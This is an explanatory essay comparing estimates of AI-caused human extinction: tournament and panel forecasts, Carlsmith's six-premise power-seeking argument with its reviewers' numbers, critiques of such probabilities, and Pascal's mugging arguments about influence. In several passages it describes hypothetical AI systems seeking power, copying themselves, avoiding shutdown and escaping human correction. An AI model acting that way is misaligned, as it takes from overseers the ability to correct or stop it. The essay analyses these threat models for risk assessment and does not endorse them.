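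The AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The tournament also covered a less extreme catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts put the chance that AI causes this by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters at 2.13%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill that many people.

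Months of argument brought the two groups' views only slightly closer, even though the organisers had designed the tournament to encourage persuasion and paid for good reasoning. That informed people still disagreed so much after hearing each other out is a reason for both sides to be less confident, but it doesn't show which side should change its estimate.

The experts in this tournament were also not entirely neutral. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years. About half of the experts who signed up dropped out, while fewer than a fifth of the superforecasters did. Those who spent months on a tournament about human extinction may have been unusually interested in it, so their 3% estimate is probably higher than a random group of AI specialists would have given.

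The Institute followed up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people from the two ends of the debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the concerned group, all experts, gave 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so peaceful but permanent disempowerment did not count.

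Again, neither group changed its forecasts much. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically valuable work by the end of the century, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

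The two groups came much closer on a broader question, whether AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The sceptics' estimate rose about 250-fold, from 0.12% for AI destroying humanity this century, when the question allowed for slower and less complete disasters. Their 0.12% estimate should therefore not be read as general confidence that AI will turn out well.

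### How well the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled for the Forecasting Research Institute to assess the forecasts' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate across all subjects, but both had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

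Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the next 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd co-founded an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, which is a reason to check his choice of forecasts. But he says his own guesses were too low, and superforecasters also underestimated progress more than experts did in the tournament.

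It is fair to give superforecasters less weight on AI than their general record would suggest. The experts made smaller errors on AI, and superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works badly when a technology improves as fast as AI does. But the experts' smaller errors don't establish that they were also right about extinction.

But a forecast of extinction depends on more than what AI will be able to do. It also depends on whether capable systems will turn against people, whether anyone will notice in time, and whether a hostile system could kill everybody. None of the questions that came due tested those three judgements, and the Institute found little relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. A superforecaster who expected powerful AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2035 would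 also not necessarily raise an estimate of the risk by 2100 by much, because both dates fall well before then.

Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) explains why forecasts of human extinction are hard to test. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, tests a prediction by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, but if everybody dies, nobody will be left to score the prediction. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, as calling 10% "not unreasonable" but adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

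### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every few months. The panel includes AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if "more than 10% of the people alive" at the beginning of a five-year period have died by its end. With about eight billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths.

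The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These estimates are probably the best current evidence about expert opinion outside AI safety, because the panelists follow AI professionally and have seen the progress of the past four years. The estimates are lower than those the tournament experts gave for the same kind of event, which were 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. But the panel is a different and broader group, so the difference doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

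The experts thought a great deal depended on speed. The Institute asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI had become merely a capable assistant to human workers, or else that it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for both 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to prompt strict rules first.

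The factor of five gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress could matter. If they took slow progress for granted in 2022, and rapid progress should raise their estimate of extinction by the same factor, their median would go from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. This probably overstates the correction, since they must have given rapid progress some weight already. On these numbers, underestimating AI progress can explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

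The Institute's summary gives the mass-death figures for experts only, but it breaks down the answers by group for a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters took the risks of AI seriously. They thought serious accidents and attacks were likely and mainly doubted that harm would reach the scale of extinction.

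Headlines about "catastrophic risk" often blur this difference. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which collected the judgements of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave each of 24 kinds of risk, including inequality and environmental harm, more than a 5% chance of causing one. The panel's estimate of 5% by 2100 is for an event with at least 800 times as many deaths as that study's threshold.

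Since September 2026 the Institute has also published forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how likely four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic think it is that a catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Institute found that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is some reason to consider these forecasts. But doing well on questions whose answers can be checked is weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict extinction. The models have also learned from human writing, quite possibly including the surveys above, so their agreement with the experts adds little independent evidence.

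The Institute introduced these forecasts by contrasting the experts' 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it described as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei's own wording was much vaguer, so he and the panel may have been estimating partly different things.

### The estimates side by side

The table below arranges the groups by the outcome they estimated, because comparing estimates of different outcomes can mislead in either direction. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would be permanent disempowerment but not mass death. If a disaster killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, that would be mass death but not an existential catastrophe. The table leaves out the London survey and Field's because neither asked for a probability.

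Outside AI safety, the estimates from AI researchers and the 2026 panel fall within the range of "one in ten or one in a hundred". The superforecasters' estimate for extinction falls outside it, and the sceptics in the follow-up estimated roughly one in 830. The sceptics' estimate is still about 1,200 times the one in a million that Gregory Lewis proposed as a conservative threshold for Pascalian worries.

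| Who | When | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | Drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what their deployers wanted | No limit | 30% |
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | Drastically less valuable future because of too little technical safety research | No limit | 20% |
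| Wider survey of safety researchers | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | No limit | 10% |
| Wider survey of safety researchers | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No limit | 10% |
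| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Follow-up, concerned group | 2023 | Extinction or million-year collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Follow-up, sceptics | 2023 | Extinction or million-year collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
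| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, AI experts | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12.3% |

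## How a figure such as one in ten is produced, and how far to trust it

Most respondents in the table above named a number that seemed right to them, because there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Nobody calculated a probability from a formula or a long record of similar events. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, showed much more of his reasoning. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) split the route to catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Twelve reviewers of the same argument gave estimates ranging from one in five million to more than three in four.

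### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would involve. Carlsmith gave this 65%, drawing on his colleagues' forecasts of AI progress.
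2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. He gave this 80%, because he expected planning and strategic understanding to be useful for many jobs. The other 20% was mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those jobs instead.
3. It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. He gave this 40%. He thought perfect alignment would be very difficult, but was unsure how hard it would be to make a system behave well in the situations it would actually meet, and he expected testing to expose many problems before release.
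4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave this 65%. He expected less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on the others, though smaller accidents might prompt a response first.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. He gave this 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still a long way from the end of human control.
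6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. He gave this 95% and said he had not thought about it very much.

The product is:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The first two premises leave a probability of 52%. The third cuts it to 21%, and the fifth cuts it from 14% to about 5%. Carlsmith's figure is relatively low mostly because he thinks safe systems probably won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that people would probably regain control after a first disaster.

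He called the estimate highly unstable. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also doubted the estimate because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and because the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers but admitted that this was difficult.

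By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not publish new figures for each premise, but higher probabilities for the first two cannot fully explain the increase. Even if both were certain, the product would be 9.9% with the other four unchanged. Companies now compete openly to build AI agents, so someone estimating the same premises today would probably give the first two higher probabilities than he did in 2021. Those changes can nearly double his original estimate, but an estimate far above 10% also requires more pessimism about alignment or about how people would respond to its failure.

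Carlsmith's most recent statement is from November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that this technology destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He gave no deadline and didn't limit the estimate to the six premises, so it doesn't show how much his view has changed since 2022.

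### How twelve reviewers reached such different answers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of the report, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the twelve reviews whose writers agreed to publication. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, gave the highest estimate, more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or one in five million. The median was about 3%, with five reviewers at 9% or more and four below 1%. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the median does not represent any wider group, but the reviews show where people disagree.

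They don't have to disagree very much on any one step. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave these answers:

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Lifland's answer divided by Aschenbrenner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become feasible | 25% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
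| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| All six | 0.5% | 30% | 58 |

Lifland's answers are typically a little under twice Aschenbrenner's. That difference is small on any single premise, but multiplied across all six it makes Lifland's final estimate 58 times Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner expected powerful AI to take longer and thought that many competing actors, better cybersecurity and help from other AI systems would make mistakes fairly easy to correct. He also thought that AI systems that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones, so he gave the last premise only 50%.

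Thorstad's estimate of one in five million depends on near certainty that two contested premises are false. He gave 0.1% to the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and 0.5% to the fifth, that a trillion-dollar disaster could grow into permanent loss of control. Replacing only those two figures with Carlsmith's raises the product to about 0.7%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. In May 2023 their median estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but much lower for the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%. Carlsmith changed his view only a little. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record helps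 less.

### Whether splitting the argument biases the result

Some readers thought the method made the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People rarely give any single step a probability near 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the product. They may also judge a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage on purpose, the world has probably handled them badly, which should make the next failure more likely. A catastrophe can also happen without one of the steps.

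A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that adding almost certain conditions, such as "and the universe has not collapsed by then", can lower an estimate made by multiplying probabilities. If people are too modest to give any condition more than 99%, adding ten of them cuts the estimate by about a tenth, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90.

The choice of which outcome to split into steps matters far more. Suppose someone divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a 60% chance, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If they instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and give each a 60% chance, the probability of survival is about 5% and that of catastrophe is about 95%. Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low, and thought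 survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Lifland made a similar complaint about how Carlsmith's report framed the question.

The reviews contain some evidence of a downward bias. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, gave answers that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole argument. Neither gap reliably measures the bias, because Kokotajlo may have added routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and multiplying a group's medians does not generally give the median of its members' products.

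Carlsmith replied that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many conditions. He also tried a version with only three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. He did not think this version removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The objection is a good reason to treat these products as somewhat low, perhaps by the factor of 1.5 in Kokotajlo's answers or the factor of five in the superforecasters'. But it cannot explain most of the disagreement among the reviewers, because nearly all of them used the same steps. Even multiplied by five, Thorstad's estimate would be only about one in a million.

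### Why people rarely give very small probabilities

A different bias probably pushes estimates up. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, they tend to give it far too much weight. The Forecasting Research Institute described this pattern in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several experiments in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%.

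Careless answers can inflate the average estimate of a small risk. Someone who believes that a risk is 0.1% can overstate it by nearly 100 percentage points but understate it by only a tenth of a point. If 99 people answer 0.1% and one carelessly types 50%, the mean is 0.6%, six times what nearly everyone believes. The median stays at 0.1%, so it is usually the safer figure to quote. But the median will also be too high if most people round "very unlikely" up to a familiar number such as 1% or 5%.

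The Institute found an effect of this kind among members of the public. When it asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, smaller by a factor of 1.5 million.

Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about why. One thought that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, while odds remind them of lotteries. The same reader noted that "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in 1,000" sounds high, though they are equal. Another suspected that the examples caused most of the effect, and suggested showing one group "0.0003%: lifetime probability of dying from lightning" and the other "1 in 6: probability a fair die will land on 5". The Institute had changed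 the format and the examples together, and this test would separate their effects.

People whose answers differ by a factor of a million between formats probably don't have a settled probability, and neither 5% nor 1 in 30 million deserves much trust. What this means for experts is less clear. A member of the Institute's staff, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the format had probably mattered less in the main tournament, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The first reader replied that "less" could still be a great deal, and imagined the change of format lowering superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten thousandfold. On that guess, the tournament's median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to roughly 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters, and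 from 3% to roughly 1 in 330,000 among experts.

Those numbers are hypothetical, and some evidence suggests that the effect is smaller among people who have thought about AI for years. The 2020 survey of safety researchers used a list of answers that made low options easy to choose, but most people did not choose them. The percentage format could have had much more influence on the 5% median among AI researchers in general, many of whom may never have considered the question.

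### How far members of the same group disagree

A median can also give a false impression of agreement. The blogger titotal plotted the individual answers from the persuasion tournament on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. On an ordinary chart, half the group's answers clump together near 0%, even though they differ by factors of thousands or millions.

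The 29 AI experts disagreed less about 2100. Apart from two much lower ones, their answers were spread fairly evenly, on the same scale, from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, however, their highest answer was about ten billion times their lowest. titotal, who is open about being generally sceptical of existential risk, also found that estimates for AI tended to vary somewhat more than estimates for other dangers.

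With a spread this wide, a group's median depends heavily on who is in the group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. That pattern could come from a reasonable general view of how well societies handle danger, or from a gloomy temperament. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe, though that is a different skill from judging the risk of extinction.

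The answers were not independent either. The tournament's background material mentioned both Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's estimate. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that many others had treated these as the pessimistic end of the scale and had not wanted to go higher. Some of the agreement among later forecasts near one in ten may come from people having read the earlier ones.

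### The argument that the forecasts are too unreliable for policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers should play no part in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would want to see the evidence, because stating a probability doesn't justify it. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes the public an explanation that reasonable people can accept. They see only three ways for a forecaster to provide one, and argue that each fails for extinction caused by AI.

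The most familiar method is to count similar cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. AI able to wipe out humanity has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. titotal similarly argues that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that any trend would apply to present systems, when the worry is about future ones.

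Forecasters can sometimes deduce a probability from a theory instead. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to the loss of human control. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates depend on shaky assumptions and don't address whether humans would keep control of it.

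That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, and their written explanations contained much the same speculation as other people's. Carlsmith's report is more careful, but each of its six inputs is still a personal judgement. Setting out the premises makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

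People can sometimes trust a forecaster without an explanation, as they do a weather forecaster who has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails too, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the exact probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to score better with 95% confidence under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. In this example, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and the second forecaster loses very little on those, so the difference is too small to detect amid the effects of luck on all the other events.

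Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimates of rare events are impossible to detect, which goes too far. Detecting them takes an enormous number of forecasts when most of the events tested are not rare. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about ten would happen, but almost certainly none will. A test made up entirely of rare events could therefore reveal the overestimation fairly quickly. It still would not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to human extinction, so their objection on that point stands.

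Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. Besides pointing to self-selection, they suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment within AI safety. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which some forecasting sites use, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone unsure whether a risk is 1% or one in a million therefore has a reason to report the higher figure. They mention that there are also reasons for underestimates, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

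Policymakers may not interpret the numbers as forecasters do. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But for anyone who weighs costs against benefits, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal, because a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk proved negligible.

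### What follows from unreliable numbers

People who decline to give a probability still have to act on one. Carlsmith wrote that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes an explicit forecast. Suppose that a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid that catastrophe for certain. The programme is worth its cost if the baseline risk is above one in 10,000. A government that rejects it because the danger is too remote is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

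This reply has limits, because the government might have refused for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk, such as doubt that the programme would work or concern that it would take away people's freedom. Even in the simple case, the choice gives only a ceiling, not an estimate. The reply works better against someone who dismisses AI risk altogether than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to prepare for a range of possibilities and object mainly to justifying burdensome restrictions with a number nobody can defend.

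Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) argues that probabilities for unique, rare or distant events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Clear forecasts about AI progress also make forecasters accountable, because everyone can see who is usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. But in the tournament, accuracy on such questions had little relationship to estimates of existential risk, so it is only a weak guide to whose p(doom) to believe.

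A reader's comment under the original essay raises a more serious objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they can be so confident if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. Policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but by the same reasoning they should also do some good if it is high. Unreliable estimates may be too high or too low, and the argument about reference classes and scoring does not show that the real figure is tiny.

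Another commenter doubted that the question is well defined. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids while ignoring what people might do about it, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their products controllable as part of making them useful. AI progress without any safety work is therefore unrealistic. The baseline risk avoids most of this problem because it includes the effect of everyone else's efforts, but forecasters still have to guess how large those efforts will be.

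### The range and the one-in-a-million threshold

Group medians for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI this century run from about 0.1% among the sceptical forecasters to 20% or more among the most worried groups, and some thoughtful individuals give estimates well outside that range in both directions. One in ten lies within the range, but so do 1% and 5%. Nobody has a method that would rule them out, so quoting 10% as though it were a measurement overstates what is known.

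All of these medians are far above Lewis's threshold of one in a million, but some individual estimates are below it, including Thorstad's and those of some superforecasters. For anyone who accepts such a low estimate, the baseline risk alone is small enough to raise Pascalian worries.

An uncertain person would find it much harder to arrive at a probability below one in a million. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Carlsmith's original 5% is about right and a 99% chance that the risk is zero. Their overall probability is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is 500 times that threshold. To get below it, they would have to think the chance that Carlsmith is roughly right is less than one in 50,000. Few people who call the subject deeply uncertain could defend being that confident that his estimate is wrong.

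This calculation can be abused. A crank could announce a 50% chance of doom next year, and anyone who gave the crank a 1% chance of being right would have to accept a 0.5% risk. The result is only as reliable as the reasons for the weight, and some decision theorists would adjust such a poorly supported estimate towards a sceptical starting point. Carlsmith's argument has earned some weight because critics have examined it step by step, and most of the reviewers, including several who thought he was too pessimistic, still ended up above one in a thousand. He also reached his probability without relying on the size of the stakes, whereas Pascal's mugger supports his demand only by promising a larger reward.

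The lower end is less reliable because answers depend on how the question is asked. If switching to odds lowered experts' answers as much as it lowered the public's, their medians would also fall far below one in a million. The thousandfold and ten-thousandfold drops that the Institute's reader imagined would still leave the tournament's medians at three or four times one in a million, so the effect would have to be larger to make the baseline risk Pascalian. Nick Szabo's complaint about poor evidence is harder to answer, because the evidence for a baseline risk of 10% is poor.

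## From the size of the risk to the difference one actor makes

People who agree that the baseline risk is 10% could still disagree about whether someone who works on AI safety is making a Pascalian bet, because that depends on how much the person's work lowers the risk. If the whole field lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, and 10,000 people contributed equally, each would have about a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A large government could have a chance thousands of times greater.

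### God's coin and the stranger

Thornley made the point in April 2026 with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people.

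You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger answers that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%, which is not low.

His answer is no reason to hand over the wallet. The 50% is the chance that things go badly if you walk away. Handing over the wallet helps only if he has the power he claims, and the chance of that is one in a bajillion. The chance that it makes a difference is half that, because he changes nothing if the coin was going to land heads anyway. Thornley agreed with a reader that the story would work just as well if God were replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

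People who say that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high also have to assume, though they usually don't say so, that if the risk is high, your chance of averting it is high too. Sometimes this is true. If a toddler is wandering towards a pond and you are the only adult nearby, the risk of drowning is high and so is your chance of preventing it. But the Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, and nobody alive can do much about that.

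A commenter raised the same worry four years earlier under Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), which gave the most careful version of the usual reply. The commenter pointed out that a risk can be large while the probability of making a difference to it is negligible, but did not think it reasonable to ignore such small reductions in risk. Lewis had partly allowed for this, writing that Pascalian worries would probably still not apply if a risk were a few orders of magnitude harder to reduce than the people trying to reduce it suppose.

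Thornley thinks the critics who call AI safety a mugging are wrong too, because the probability that you personally avert a catastrophe "isn't that small". He argues that the outcome is still unsettled and that you are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so you can influence them through a short chain of people. One reader agreed and added that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and that American politicians of both parties already distrust large technology companies.

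That is a weak basis for an estimate, since someone who can reach powerful people may not change what they do. Suppose a message has to pass through four people, the last of whom runs a country or an AI company, and each has a one in ten chance of being convinced. The leader then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting. If the action has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the person who started the chain has a one in a million chance of making the difference. With a one in three chance at each step, the result is about 1 in 8,000. Trying repeatedly and through several acquaintances improves the odds. A short chain is compatible with any of these results, and Thornley claims only that the chance is "way higher than 1 in a bajillion".

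Another reader complained that the essay attacked a straw man, since everyone they knew who declined to donate to AI safety declined because they doubted that donating would influence the outcome. Thornley replied that this was his point, and that people should argue about the probability of influence instead of p(doom). Robert Wiblin had estimated that probability in 2015, at about 1 in 17,000 for each member of a five-person team.

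### Who is choosing

One reader defended the usual reply on the grounds that it is mostly about policy. In this reader's view, the critic accepts that strong action by society would reduce the danger but suspects that the danger is too remote to justify it, so a high baseline risk fully answers the objection. The reader thought that people who quote p(doom) are generally discussing what the United States or the world should do, and only rarely whether one person should change jobs.

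Thornley had mostly heard people give the reply to individuals who worried that the argument for a career in AI safety was a Pascal's mugging. He said the missing premise is far too doubtful to leave unstated for those individuals, but accepted that it is uncontroversial for the US government or the whole world.

A government can fund research, require companies to test models before releasing them, and negotiate limits with other countries. If such measures removed a fifth of a 10% risk of catastrophe, they would lower it by two percentage points, or one in 50. If they removed only a hundredth, the reduction would still be one in 1,000. The government's chance of preventing a catastrophe would be below one in a million only if everything it could do removed less than a hundred-thousandth of that 10% risk.

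Someone can still oppose the measures because they cost too much, because development would move abroad, or because they would make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI would. These are ordinary objections to a policy, and calling the policy a Pascal's mugging doesn't strengthen them.

Governments also consist of people. A minister may have a lot of influence over what a government does, while a junior official or a voter has little. Someone can therefore consistently think that their country should spend heavily on AI safety and that their own chance of affecting the outcome is tiny.

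Donors fall between individuals and governments, depending on how much they can give. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2023) argues that the case for prioritizing the far future survives even if people ignore very small probabilities. According to a summary of her paper, she thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. To be conservative, she assumes that the risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years is 0.1% and that the money would remove one hundredth of it. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion.

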